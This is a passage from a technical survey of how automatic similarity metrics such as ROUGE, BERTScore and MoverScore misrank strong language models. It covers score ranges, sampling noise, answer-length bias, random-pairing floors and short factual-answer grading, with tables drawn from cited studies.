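Metrics might fail on pairs of systems with close scores because the systems are similar, or because today's systems are too good for metrics that researchers chose using much weaker systems. A metric could still detect a large difference between two strong LLMs if similarity is the cause, but it might not if high quality is the cause.

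Peyrard (2019), in *Studying Summarization Evaluation Metrics in the Appropriate Scoring Range*, argued that high scores are themselves a problem. Nobody had human ratings for high-scoring summaries at the time, so Peyrard tested whether the metrics agreed with one another. An algorithm built about 160,000 summaries from sentences in the source articles, trying to maximise one metric at a time. The summaries ranged from random to near the highest possible score, and Peyrard kept those that beat a standard baseline on at least one metric.

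The tau between ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L was 0.71 over the whole range and 0.53 for summaries by real systems in the TAC campaigns. For the top-scoring summaries it was −0.19, so summaries that scored higher on one metric tended to score lower on the other. Peyrard concluded that at least some of the metrics must be far from human judgement for top-scoring summaries, but that existing ratings were not enough to tell which.

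Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) replied in *Metrics also Disagree in the Low Scoring Range* that the cause was the width of the range. They repeated the experiment, this time comparing three equally wide bands of the range. The table gives the tau between pairs of metrics.

| Metrics | Dataset | Whole range | Low third | Middle third | Top third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | TAC | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
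| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | TAC | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-1 | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore and ROUGE-2 | CNN/Daily Mail | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Agreement was low in every third, and not lowest in the top third. The researchers suggest that summaries within a narrow band are hard to rank because they are alike.

Peyrard had anticipated this objection. The metrics agreed on the TAC summaries, even though these covered 35% of the full range, slightly less than the 38% covered by the top-scoring summaries. However, real systems wrote the TAC summaries, whereas the top-scoring ones came from an algorithm that raised one metric at a time, which tends to produce summaries that do well on that metric and less well on others.

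The way both studies selected summaries probably pushed the correlations towards zero or below. Peyrard's top set includes a summary with a poor ROUGE-2 score only if it did well on some other metric. The reply divides summaries into thirds by their average score across metrics, and among summaries with nearly the same average, a higher score on one metric means lower scores on others. Comparing the thirds is still informative because this effect applies to all of them, and the comparison favours the reply.

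#### Evidence from human ratings

Neither study used human ratings, but the translation data support the same explanation. The organisers of the 2019 competition had found that, in seven of 18 language pairs, metrics agreed less with human raters when only the best systems were compared. Mathur and colleagues instead calculated correlations for each group of four adjacent systems in the ranking, from worst to best, and found that they fluctuated at every level of quality. For German–English, BLEU's correlation with the human ratings was 1 for the systems ranked second to fifth and −1 for the top four, although the two groups shared three systems. Four systems are too few for a meaningful correlation, and Mathur and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from these data whether metrics get worse as systems get better.

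The REALSumm ratings allow a similar test for summaries, and ROUGE-2 did surprisingly well. Bhandari and colleagues divided the 25 systems into 11 extractive ones, which copy sentences from the article, and 14 abstractive ones, which write their own. They then calculated each metric's correlation with the human scores for only the best *k* systems, varying *k*. Among the abstractive systems, ROUGE-2 stayed highly correlated however small *k* was. When they mixed both types, every metric's correlation fell as *k* shrank, in some cases below zero. They ran no significance tests on this result because there were so few systems.

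This seems to conflict with the correlation of zero on close pairs from the same collection, but both results are compatible with ROUGE-2 being useful for systems that write in a similar way and differ clearly in how much of the reference's content they cover. The close pairs include some with one extractive and one abstractive system, where a difference in writing style can outweigh a small difference in content. The best abstractive systems may also have been more than half a ROUGE point apart.

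High quality may still matter because, as the previous section explained, a summary that improves on its reference does not score higher for it. The REALSumm scores cannot show this effect, because they count only how much of the reference a summary covers. *References Matter* reports weaker correlations for LLMs, but it does not separate the effect of high quality from that of similar quality, because the LLMs were probably both better than the older systems and closer together in quality.

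### Sampling noise and insensitivity

A metric can score the worse system higher because the test set happens to suit that system, or because the metric rewards something other than quality. A larger test set reduces only the first kind of error.

The first kind is easy to calculate. For each item, take the difference between the two systems' scores, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences. With $n$ items, the 95% margin of error on the average difference is about

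$$1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The table assumes that $s$ is 10 points, which is plausible for ROUGE-1 given the spread of scores in RECOM.

| Items in the test set | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|
| 48 (GUMSum) | 2.83 |
| 100 (SummEval) | 1.96 |
| 500 | 0.88 |
| 1,537 | 0.50 |
| 11,490 (CNN/Daily Mail) | 0.18 |

A gain of 0.5 points could therefore easily be noise on 500 articles, but not on the full CNN/Daily Mail test set. On this assumption, 21 of the 23 published gains that Deutsch and colleagues collected are larger than the margin of error. Those systems do have higher average ROUGE scores than their rivals, but it is still unclear whether their summaries are better.

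If a metric favours the worse of two systems by 0.5 points, perhaps because that system's wording is closer to the references, a larger test set makes the wrong ranking more likely. A test with 500 items would put the worse system first about 87% of the time, and one with 11,490 items would do so practically every time.

The 2022 study shows that a metric can rank systems consistently without matching human judgement. Deutsch and colleagues drew pairs of random samples from the test set and compared the rankings that each metric produced on the two samples. With 100 articles per sample, tau was typically 0.6 to 0.8. With samples as large as the full test set, it was close to 1, so the ranking hardly changed. Yet the ROUGE-1 ranking had a tau of only 0.45 with the human ratings on SummEval. A significance test on ROUGE scores has the same limitation, since it doesn't test whether human raters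 would agree with the difference.

### Recent scores for stronger models

#### Summaries of very long texts

*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for models that read very long inputs, shows how much ROUGE can miss in long summaries. It scored the same summaries with ROUGE-L and with an LLM judge, GPT-4o. Given a list of the separate claims in the reference, the judge counts how many the candidate supports (recall) and how many of the candidate's sentences the reference supports (precision). The claim score is the F1 of the two, or zero if the judge finds the text incoherent or repetitive.

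The table gives the results for nine models with inputs of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. The texts were sets of legal documents and novels.

| Model | ROUGE-L, legal | Claim score, legal | ROUGE-L, novels | Claim score, novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.1 | 58.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-4o | 23.8 | 53.5 | 17.0 | 32.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8 | 44.0 | 14.5 | 29.2 |
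| Llama 3.1, 70B | 23.6 | 43.9 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.3 | 39.7 | 16.4 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 24.7 | 38.8 | 17.3 | 15.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 21.2 | 15.9 | 12.4 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 22.0 | 15.1 | 16.4 | 3.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 15.6 | 10.0 | 11.9 | 0.2 |

On novels, GPT-4o scores 0.6 ROUGE-L points higher than the smallest Llama model, but its claim score is more than ten times as high. All the Llama models, GPT-4o and Gemini score within 1.3 ROUGE-L points of one another, while their claim scores range from 3.1 to 34.5.

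On the legal documents, ROUGE-L also orders nine of the 36 pairs of models differently from the claim score, and it ranks Claude 3.5 Sonnet lower in five of those. The smallest Llama model scores 2.2 ROUGE-L points higher than Claude, although Claude's claim score is almost three times as high.

Both scores use the same references, so the references' choice of facts cannot explain the difference. Another result suggests that the claim score is more accurate. Yen and colleagues cut off the end of each novel to fit different input lengths, so a model with a longer input received more of the story. When they increased the input from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's claim score rose from 13.6 to 32.9, but its ROUGE-L rose only from 15.9 to 17.0. They also compared the judge's decisions on the novels with human judgements, and found a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall, where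 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

GPT-4o judged its own summaries along with the others, which could have favoured them, but it gave Gemini the highest score on both datasets. Scoring incoherent texts as zero also widens the gaps between strong and weak models. ROUGE-L and the claim scores do not conflict on the top two models. Gemini leads on both metrics for the legal documents, and on novels the two models tie on ROUGE-L but differ by 1.6 points on claim score.

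#### Four LLMs with human ratings

*References Matter* allows a direct comparison of metric scores and human ratings for LLMs, using the one-sentence summaries of GUMSum. The table adds the remaining human ratings to those given earlier. The raters also picked the best and worst summary of each document from a set that included five human-written ones.

| Model | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Picked as best | Picked as worst | Ranked first by |
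|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 4.75 | 4.48 | 4.82 | 4.26 | 17% | 3% | BERTScore |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.66 | 4.33 | 4.68 | 4.23 | 16% | 12% | – |
| GPT-4o | 4.42 | 4.61 | 4.74 | 4.07 | 11% | 12% | ROUGE-1 |
| Llama 3, 3B | 4.71 | 4.14 | 4.78 | 4.09 | 12% | 20% | ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L |

ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L gave the highest score to the model whose summaries the raters most often called the worst. ROUGE-1 scored GPT-4o highest, although it had the lowest ratings for relevance and coherence and the best only for consistency. Only BERTScore scored Claude highest, and Claude did best overall.

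BERTScore's success here may be luck. A random choice among four models would be right a quarter of the time, and the BERTScore ranking on GUMSum often changed when the researchers used a different reference. The human ratings are also uncertain, since they come from only three raters and 48 documents. The difference of 0.19 in relevance between Claude and GPT-4o could partly be due to chance. The difference between Claude and Llama in how often raters picked them as the worst is much less likely to be.

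#### Studies in which the rankings agree

Models can still be ranked correctly when their scores are close or overlap. *CARTS* (2025), a study of short summaries for recommendation services, compared five LLMs in four categories using BERTScore and an LLM judge. Both ranked GPT-4o first. Across the categories, BERTScore ranged from 0.631 to 0.700 for GPT-4o and from 0.565 to 0.695 for GPT-3.5, the weakest model. The judge separated the two much more clearly, giving GPT-4o scores above 0.89 and GPT-3.5 scores of about 0.60. The overlap in BERTScore exaggerates how similar the models were, because some categories produce higher scores than others for every model. GPT-3.5 also often exceeded the length limit, which matters to a service with little screen space.

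A test with more recent models also found agreement. *MemoryCD* (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write and summarise reviews in the style of particular users. The same three models then graded all the outputs from 1 to 10 by comparing them with what the users had written. For book reviews, the ranking by average grade matched the ranking by ROUGE-L and BLEU, with Gemini first on both tasks.

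This is weaker support for ROUGE than it may seem. Three models can be ranked in only six ways, so a chance match on one task is not very unlikely. The judges also compared each output with the user's own text, and when the task is to imitate a particular writer, much of quality is resemblance to the reference. Each judge favoured its own outputs, and the same text could get different grades on different runs. Averaging the judges' grades can hide these problems, and their individual rankings did not all agree.

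#### No single human ranking

Human rankings of leading models can depend on the dataset. When Liu and colleagues had people rank summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, the order of the models changed across the five datasets, which included Chinese novels, science news and European legislation. Three raters judged each of the 1,820 samples, far more than the 48 documents in GUMSum. Rankings by LLM judges, which excluded each judge's grades for its own summaries, also varied by dataset. Even if ROUGE ranked these models correctly on news articles, the result might not hold for novels or legal texts.

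## Chance similarity and answer length in the score differences

Two texts on different subjects still share some words, so even an answer to the wrong question scores above zero. That score depends partly on the answer's length, so one model can outscore another because its answers are shorter or longer, even if they are no better. In the RECOM data, length accounts for most of the difference in BERTScore between the five models.

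### Scores for answers to the wrong question

Krishnappa and colleagues built RECOM from 132,728 posts made on r/AskReddit in September 2025. They took the 25,000 posts with the most comments, sampled 15,000 of them, and dropped any question that at least one model declined to answer, which left 11,528. All five models are older than the posts, so the replies cannot have been in their training data.

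Every direct reply served as a reference. Questions have a median of 14 replies and a mean of 56, which makes almost 648,000 comparisons per model. The researchers kept only the best-matching reply's score for ROUGE and BERTScore, but averaged the scores over all replies for whole-text cosine similarity and MoverScore. MoverScore measures how far the token embeddings of one text would have to move to match those of the other.

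To measure chance similarity, they then compared each question's replies with the same model's answer to a different question. The average score of these mismatched pairs is the random-pairing floor. The matched and mismatched pairs use the same answers, so answer length and style cannot explain why a model scores higher when its answers are paired with the right questions.

| Metric | Five models, right question | Average floor | Largest *d* between two models |
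|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 16.7 to 21.8 | 12.3 | 0.40 |
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3 to 86.6 | 84.3 | 0.53 |
| BERTScore precision, raw | 84.8 to 86.7 | 83.5 | 0.63 |
| MoverScore | −2.1 to −0.8 | −6.7 | 0.37 |
| Whole-text cosine | 28.6 to 29.2 | 4.7 | below 0.1 |

BERTScore precision separates the models best, but its *d* for validity is only about 0.8, compared with about 2 for whole-text cosine, which barely separates the models. No metric did well on both measures. Validity here shows only that a metric responds to whether an answer is on topic. Krishnappa and colleagues did not test whether any of the metrics track how good the answer is.

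The average floor conceals large differences between the models. The next table gives each model's own floor, with BERTScore precision rescaled.

| Model | Average words | Precision, right question | Precision, wrong question | ROUGE-1, right question | ROUGE-1, wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14 | 23.7 | 13 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4 | 12 | 25.1 | 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1 | 8 | 23.3 | 16 |
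| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 16.9 | 7 | 22.2 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.7 | 6 | 23.4 | 17 |

BERTScore precision ranks the models in exact order of answer length, shortest first, even when each answer is scored against the reference for a different question. Qwen leads Llama by 10.4 points with the right references and by about 7.6 with the wrong ones. An answer's quality cannot raise its score on a question it does not address, so roughly three quarters of Qwen's lead must come from length or some other feature of its style.

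On ROUGE-1, longer answers tend to score higher by chance. Qwen and Llama score within 0.4 points of each other on the right questions, but Qwen is about 11 points above its own floor and Llama only about 6. Scores can therefore be close because a difference in floors offsets a difference in the margins above them. Subtracting the floor is only a partial correction, because a very short answer is also more likely to match some short reply exactly.

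### Removing the effect of length

Krishnappa and colleagues used a regression to estimate how much of each gap between models comes from length. They pooled the 57,640 answers by all five models and fitted one straight line,

$$s_i = \alpha + \beta w_i + e_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score of answer $i$, $w_i$ is its number of words, and $\beta$ is the change in score for each extra word. The residual $e_i$ is the part of the score that the line does not predict. They then recalculated the effect sizes between models, using the residuals in place of the scores.

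After this adjustment, the largest *d* for BERTScore precision was only 0.09, down from 0.63, and the largest for F1 was 0.11, down from 0.53. So little was left because raw precision falls almost linearly with answer length across the five models. Qwen's raw precision is 1.91 points higher than Llama's and its answers are 20.9 words shorter, a difference of about 0.09 points per word. A straight line through these two models, with precision plotted against answer length, passes within about 0.05 points of the other three.

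All the models have to share one line, because a line fitted separately to each model would pass through that model's own average. Each model's residuals would then average zero, and every difference between models would disappear, whatever its cause.

The shared line has the opposite weakness, because it treats any difference that varies with length as an effect of length. If Qwen's short answers really were better, the regression would remove that advantage too. With only five models, two terse and three wordier, the regression alone cannot reliably separate these explanations. The wrong-question scores are stronger evidence, because quality cannot explain them, and they also indicate that most of the gap comes from length or style.

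MoverScore hardly changed, with its largest *d* falling from 0.37 to 0.34, because length predicts almost none of its variation. It must therefore reflect some other difference between the models. That difference could be in quality or in style, and we can't tell which without human ratings.

#### Why precision favours short answers

BERTScore precision is an average over the candidate's tokens, so an extra token lowers it if that token's best match is worse than the average. Falcon answered "Brushing my teeth." when asked about the first thing it does after waking up. Some human reply probably contains nearly the same words, which would give an almost perfect precision. Llama answered "Park Ranger" when asked for the least stressful job, and added two sentences of reasons. A human reply that only names the job contains nothing similar to those reasons, so they would probably lower the precision.

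Suppose the first three tokens of an answer have best matches averaging 0.95, and the 27 tokens of explanation that follow have best matches averaging 0.84. Precision is 0.95 for the first three tokens alone and (3 × 0.95 + 27 × 0.84)/30, or 0.851, for the full answer. The explanation lowers the score even though it may be exactly what the person asking wanted.

The models' recall ranged only from 88.1 to 88.7, so it did little to offset this, even though a longer answer gives each reference token more possible matches. When an answer is compared with many reference replies, the best recall probably tends to come from a short reply, because almost any answer can match its few tokens.

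### The earlier version without a floor

An earlier version of the study, *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (Krishnappa, Das and colleagues, 2026), shows that a similarity score can mislead when there is no chance-level score to compare it with. It compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B on 11,515 questions. Llama-3.1-8B also wrote the single reference for each question by summarising the human replies.

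The cosine between whole-text embeddings averaged 99.10 to 99.51 for the four models, while BLEU-1, a measure of shared words, was below 8. Krishnappa and colleagues interpreted this as near-perfect agreement in meaning despite different wording, and called it a paradox. They did not calculate what unrelated texts would score.

One of their own examples casts doubt on this interpretation. When asked for the strangest unsolved mystery, Gemma named the disappearance of Amelia Earhart. The reference mentions the pyramids, the Bermuda Triangle and a missing TV remote, but not Earhart, and the cosine was still 99.52. In another example, a bare list of office words such as "schedule" and "meeting" scored 97.95 against a reference that only described the kinds of replies people gave.

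A rough calculation suggests that unrelated texts would score about as high. This version used RoBERTa-large and averaged the token vectors of each text before taking the cosine. If the vectors of random tokens have an average cosine of $a$ because they share a common component, averaging $n$ of them preserves that component and shrinks the rest. For two unrelated texts of $n$ tokens, the expected cosine is about

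$$\frac{a}{a + (1-a)/n}$$

With $a = 0.745$, the value that Timkey and van Schijndel found for a smaller RoBERTa, and $n = 40$, this gives 0.992. The calculation assumes that the rest of each vector varies independently from token to token, which is only approximately true, but it shows that a cosine of 99 can occur without any agreement in meaning. In the later version, the researchers switched to an encoder designed for comparing sentences and added the floor, and the cosine fell to about 29.

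#### A narrow range with a large effect size

BERTScore F1 ranged from 83.29 for Gemma to 84.83 for Mistral in the earlier version. The scores of individual answers also varied little, with standard deviations of 1.77 and 1.61 points, so the gap of 1.54 points is a large effect (*d* = 0.91, using the pooled standard deviation). The cosine scores of the same two models differed by only 0.31 points, but their standard deviations were 0.27 and 0.16, which implies a *d* of about 1.4. A narrow range of system scores therefore does not by itself mean that a metric separates models weakly.

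These large effects may also come from answer length, which the earlier version did not control. Gemma had the lowest recall of the four models but the second-highest precision, as one would expect if its answers were short. Its BLEU-1 of 0.57 also suggests short answers, because BLEU penalises candidates that are shorter than the reference. Short answers left much of the reference unmatched in this version, where the references were summaries of whole discussions, but they were an advantage in the later version, where the references were short human replies.

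### Similar models or insensitive metrics

Krishnappa and colleagues found that, once they controlled for length, BERTScore separated the five models about as weakly as whole-text cosine similarity did. They accept that this could mean either that the models are similar or that the metrics are insensitive, and they had no independent ranking of the models to show which.

Three LLM judges, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B, graded the answers to 1,000 of the questions from 1 to 5, once for relevancy to the question and once for faithfulness to the views in the human replies. All three clearly separated mismatched answers, which averaged 1.2 for relevancy, from real ones, which averaged 4.1 to 4.6. But on faithfulness, the largest *d* between any two models was only 0.10 to 0.16, depending on the judge.

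This makes it more plausible that the models are similar, at least in how well their answers reflect the replies. They are also close in size. On relevancy, however, the largest gaps between the models' grades were 0.40 to 0.57. The judges preferred the models with longer answers, while BERTScore precision ranked the models in the opposite order. The judges had to grade how directly and completely an answer addressed the question. Longer answers may deserve higher grades for completeness, or the judges may favour length itself. Nobody has checked their grades on these questions against human ratings.

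The scores may be close partly because the metrics are insensitive and partly because the models are similar. Separating these explanations would require models with a known, large difference in quality. The novel summaries in the previous section come closer to such a test, and GPT-4o scored less than a point above a one-billion-parameter model on ROUGE-L there. The metric is therefore probably insensitive for long summaries, but this result does not show that the five RECOM models differ.

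#### An untested explanation

Krishnappa and colleagues suggest that the contrastive training of its encoder explains why whole-text cosine detects unrelated answers well but separates models poorly. This training moves the embeddings of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart, so five sensible answers to one question would have similar embeddings, far from those of answers to other questions. BERTScore's encoder did not have this training, so it might preserve more of the differences between models.

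The researchers present this as a hypothesis and did not test it. A direct test would compare one encoder before and after contrastive training. In the earlier version, the cosine metric used an encoder without such training and did separate Mistral from Gemma, but this is weak support because the models and references were also different. There is also less to explain after controlling for length, which almost eliminates BERTScore's advantage over cosine at separating the five models.

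### Length effects on summaries

ROUGE F1 often rises with answer length, although researchers expected it to penalise the extra length that recall rewards. Since F1 equals $2M/(N_{cand}+N_{ref})$, an extra word raises it on average whenever the word's chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, a chance of just over 20% is enough. Common words such as "the" can easily reach that until the candidate has matched every copy in the reference.

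In *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019) measured how ROUGE changes with summary length on CNN/Daily Mail articles. ROUGE-1 F1 rose steeply up to about 100 words, then slowly declined. The 16 systems they compared wrote summaries averaging 43 to 85 words, a range in which scores still rise with length. A program that picked random sentences from the article scored 24.5 points at 43 words and 29.6 at 85. Length alone raised its score by about five points, ten times the half-point lead of a typical new system in the papers that Deutsch and colleagues examined.

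To correct for this, Sun and colleagues divided each system's score by the score of random sentences of the same total length. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Words | ROUGE-1 F1 | Random sentences | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 85 | 40.1 | 29.6 | 1.35 |
| Pointer-generator with coverage, a neural system | 62 | 39.2 | 28.0 | 1.40 |
| Neural sentence extractor | 82 | 40.9 | 29.6 | 1.38 |
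| The same extractor with compression | 43 | 36.2 | 24.5 | 1.47 |

The correction reverses some conclusions. Compressing the extracted sentences lowers ROUGE by 4.7 points but improves the ratio, and the pointer-generator moves ahead of the article's first three sentences. The ratio may overcorrect, though, because, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a short summary can more easily beat random sentences by a large percentage.

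Length also affects ROUGE scores for headlines, though at a smaller scale. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a trivial method that copies the first words of the source. Copying about 18 words scored 4.2 ROUGE-1 points higher than copying the usual 8. Summaries of very different lengths can also get nearly identical scores. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes two systems with very similar ROUGE-1 F1 on CNN/Daily Mail, even though one system's summaries were about 40% longer than the other's.

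Length often affects BERTScore in the opposite way. In *Length Does Matter*, Guo and Vosoughi (2023) studied 14 metrics on news articles, how-to guides and Reddit posts. They compared summaries whose sources and references had similar lengths, then shuffled the summaries so that each was scored against the reference for a different item. As in RECOM, this removed any link between length and quality. The table gives the predicted change in score when a summary moves up ten percentiles in length.

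| Metric | News | How-to guides | Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | +0.46 | +0.86 | +0.30 |
| MoverScore | +0.04 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| BERTScore | −0.42 | −1.05 | −1.12 |

The RECOM floors show the same pattern, with ROUGE-1 higher for long answers and BERTScore higher for short ones. But when Guo and Vosoughi compared the summaries with their own references, longer summaries had slightly higher BERTScores for news and how-to guides, and lower scores only for Reddit posts. The extra words in a real summary are more likely to have a good match in the reference than words about something else.

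Different metrics can favour different lengths in the same comparison. Janakiraman and Ghoraani (2025), in *An Empirical Comparison of Text Summarization*, had 17 LLMs write summaries of 50, 100 and 150 tokens. Factual consistency, scored by a metric that checks each summary against its source, was best at 50 tokens, while perceived quality, graded by LLMs, was best at 150. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-Turbo's summaries had high BERTScores against the references but low ones against the full articles, and attributes this to their short length.

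When a reference is very short, extra words in an answer soon have nothing left to match. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that ROUGE-L F1 favours short answers to factual questions.

### Comparing models at equal length

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to have the models write texts of the same length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) used only references of 95 to 105 words, which left 286 CNN/Daily Mail articles, and asked every model for 100 words. With the 10-point standard deviation assumed in the previous section, the margin of error on 286 articles is about 1.2 ROUGE-1 points, so a typical published gain would be undetectable. Models also do not always follow a length instruction. All five RECOM models had the same 50-word limit, yet the longest answers were on average 2.8 times as long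 as the shortest.

Another option is to compare only outputs of similar length, as *Discrete Optimization* recommends for headlines. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2025) have LLM judges compare answers only within the same length interval.

Researchers can also adjust the scores for length afterwards. Guo and Vosoughi trained a statistical model to predict the score a summary would get if it were as long as its reference, and removed part of the predicted difference. The average Kendall's tau between the 14 metrics and human coherence ratings rose from about 0.24 to 0.34, but tau stayed the same for BERTScore and ROUGE-L and fell from 0.36 to 0.30 for ROUGE-1. The test covered only 14 systems, and the researchers chose the adjustment strength that worked best on those same ratings.

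A longer summary can hold more information, so removing the effect of length from scores is not always desirable. When Sun and colleagues had people rate the openings of news articles as summaries, the average informativeness rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7 as the word limit increased from 50 to 110. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* therefore recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality. Readers who want a brief answer can then choose differently from those who want a complete one.

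Krishnappa and colleagues recommend reporting the lengths of the candidates and references in every comparison, and adding length-adjusted scores when candidates are more than twice as long as references. Applying that threshold would have missed the effect in their own data, where no model's answers averaged more than about 1.7 times the length of the replies. They also recommend reporting length-adjusted effect sizes whenever a metric is used to compare models, which would have revealed the effect.

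## Scoring short factual answers by similarity

If the reference answer to a question is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital of France is Paris" gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of only 0.286, because five of its six words are not in the reference. If the full sentence is the reference, the wrong reply "The capital of France is Lyon" gets 0.833, while the correct one-word reply "Paris" gets 0.286.

One wrong word barely changes a summary's score. One word can decide whether a short factual answer is right, but the score depends heavily on how many other words the reply contains. When the reference is one word and a reply of $n$ words contains it once, F1 is $2/(n+1)$, which is 1 for a one-word reply, 0.286 for six words and 0.154 for twelve.

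### Exact match and token F1

The usual scores for short answers are exact match and token F1. *BOS Summary* (2026) still uses both and describes the usual preparation, in which the program puts both texts in lower case and deletes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is then 1 if the two texts are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 is ROUGE-1 F1 computed on the remaining words. If the dataset lists several acceptable answers, such as a person's aliases, the program keeps the best score.

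The examples below about Napoleon, sea levels and rain come from *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian, Buck and colleagues, 2022).

| Reference | Candidate | Correct? | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | Yes | 0 | 0.33 |
| Napoleon's (army) | Napoleon | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | Yes | 0 | 0 |
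| June 24, 1896 | 24 June 1896 | Yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| June 24, 1896 | 1896-06-24 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| June 24, 1896 | June 25, 1896 | No | 0 | 0.67 |
| infrequent rain | rain | No | 0 | 0.67 |

Bulian and colleagues collected answers to questions in the SQuAD dataset from systems that copy a phrase out of a Wikipedia passage. Human raters considered 55% of the answers that did not exactly match the reference to be equivalent to it.

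Listing more acceptable answers brings token F1 closer to human judgement. The best system, Luke, scored 87.3 with one reference per question and 95.0 with all the listed references, about three per question on average. Human raters put its accuracy at 96.8%. But no list covers every phrasing. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) accepts aliases and still finds that exact match gives lower scores than an LLM judge, because correct answers often contain extra words.

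On the SQuAD answers, with the best cut-off for each metric, token F1 agreed with the raters on 83% of the test pairs and BERTScore on 71%. A model that Bulian and colleagues trained to recognise equivalent answers agreed with them on 90%.

### How wordiness distorts comparisons between models

Suppose every reference is a single word, correct answers contain it once, and wrong answers match nothing. Four imaginary models would get these averages:

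| Model | Correct answers | Words per answer | Average ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 6 | 17.1 |
| B | 70% | 6 | 20.0 |
| C | 60% | 1 | 60.0 |
| D | 20% | 1 | 20.0 |

B is ten percentage points more accurate than A but scores only 2.9 points higher. C has the same accuracy as A but scores 43 points higher because it leaves out the rest of the sentence. D ties with B despite getting far fewer answers right. If the references were full sentences like the one about Paris, A and B would score 93.3 and 95.0, a gap of only 1.7 points.

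Real models show similar distortions. In *The Illusion of Progress* (August 2025), Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. They graded each answer with a common rule, which counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L F1 is at least 0.3, and with an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer's meaning with the reference.

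The ROUGE rule rejects "The capital of France is Paris" when the reference is "Paris". It accepts "23 episodes" when the reference is "24 episodes", because half the words match.

The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader accepted. "Examples" means that the prompt included five sample questions with short answers.

| Dataset | Prompt | Llama, ROUGE | Mistral, ROUGE | Llama, judge | Mistral, judge |
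|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | No examples | 24.2 | 7.8 | 43.2 | 39.0 |
| NQ-Open | Examples | 28.1 | 20.9 | 29.2 | 35.8 |
| SQuAD | No examples | 20.2 | 5.8 | 25.0 | 25.3 |
| SQuAD | Examples | 22.0 | 16.0 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | No examples | 58.8 | 29.0 | 71.1 | 64.8 |
| TriviaQA | Examples | 63.7 | 53.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |

Llama leads in all six rows when scored by ROUGE but in only two when scored by the judge. On SQuAD without examples, Llama is more than three times as accurate as Mistral by ROUGE, but the two are equally accurate by the judge's scores.

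Wordiness is the likely reason. Every prompt asked for the briefest possible answer, but the models often gave longer ones, and Janiak and colleagues report that ROUGE's most frequent error was marking correct but wordy answers wrong. Adding short sample answers raised Mistral's ROUGE accuracy on NQ-Open from 7.8% to 20.9%, even though the judge accepted slightly fewer of its answers.

ROUGE also hid a large change in Llama's behaviour. With sample answers in the prompt, Llama's ROUGE accuracy on NQ-Open rose by 3.9 points, but its accuracy according to the judge fell by 14. It declined to answer 692 questions, up from 139, an increase equal to about 15% of the dataset. Its remaining answers probably matched the references' format better, which offset the refusals in its ROUGE score.

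### Hallucination detection under a better grader

Janiak and colleagues mainly studied hallucination detectors, which are meant to identify a model's false answers, often by measuring the model's uncertainty. To test a detector, researchers must establish which answers are false, and many have used ROUGE for this.

To check the two graders, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers on NQ-Open. The published precision, recall and agreement figures imply that they found 70 answers wrong and 130 correct, and that the graders did as follows:

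| Grader | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Same verdict as people | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L, threshold 0.3 | 67 of 70 | 100 of 130 | 97 of 200 | 0.142 |
| LLM judge | 67 of 70 | 24 of 130 | 173 of 200 | 0.723 |

ROUGE and the judge both rejected nearly all the false answers, but ROUGE also rejected most of the correct ones. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two disagreed, so these figures don't show how either would do on a random sample. Disagreement is common anyway. On NQ-Open, ROUGE accepted 7.8% of the answers Mistral gave without examples and the judge accepted 39.0%, so they disagreed on at least 31% of them.

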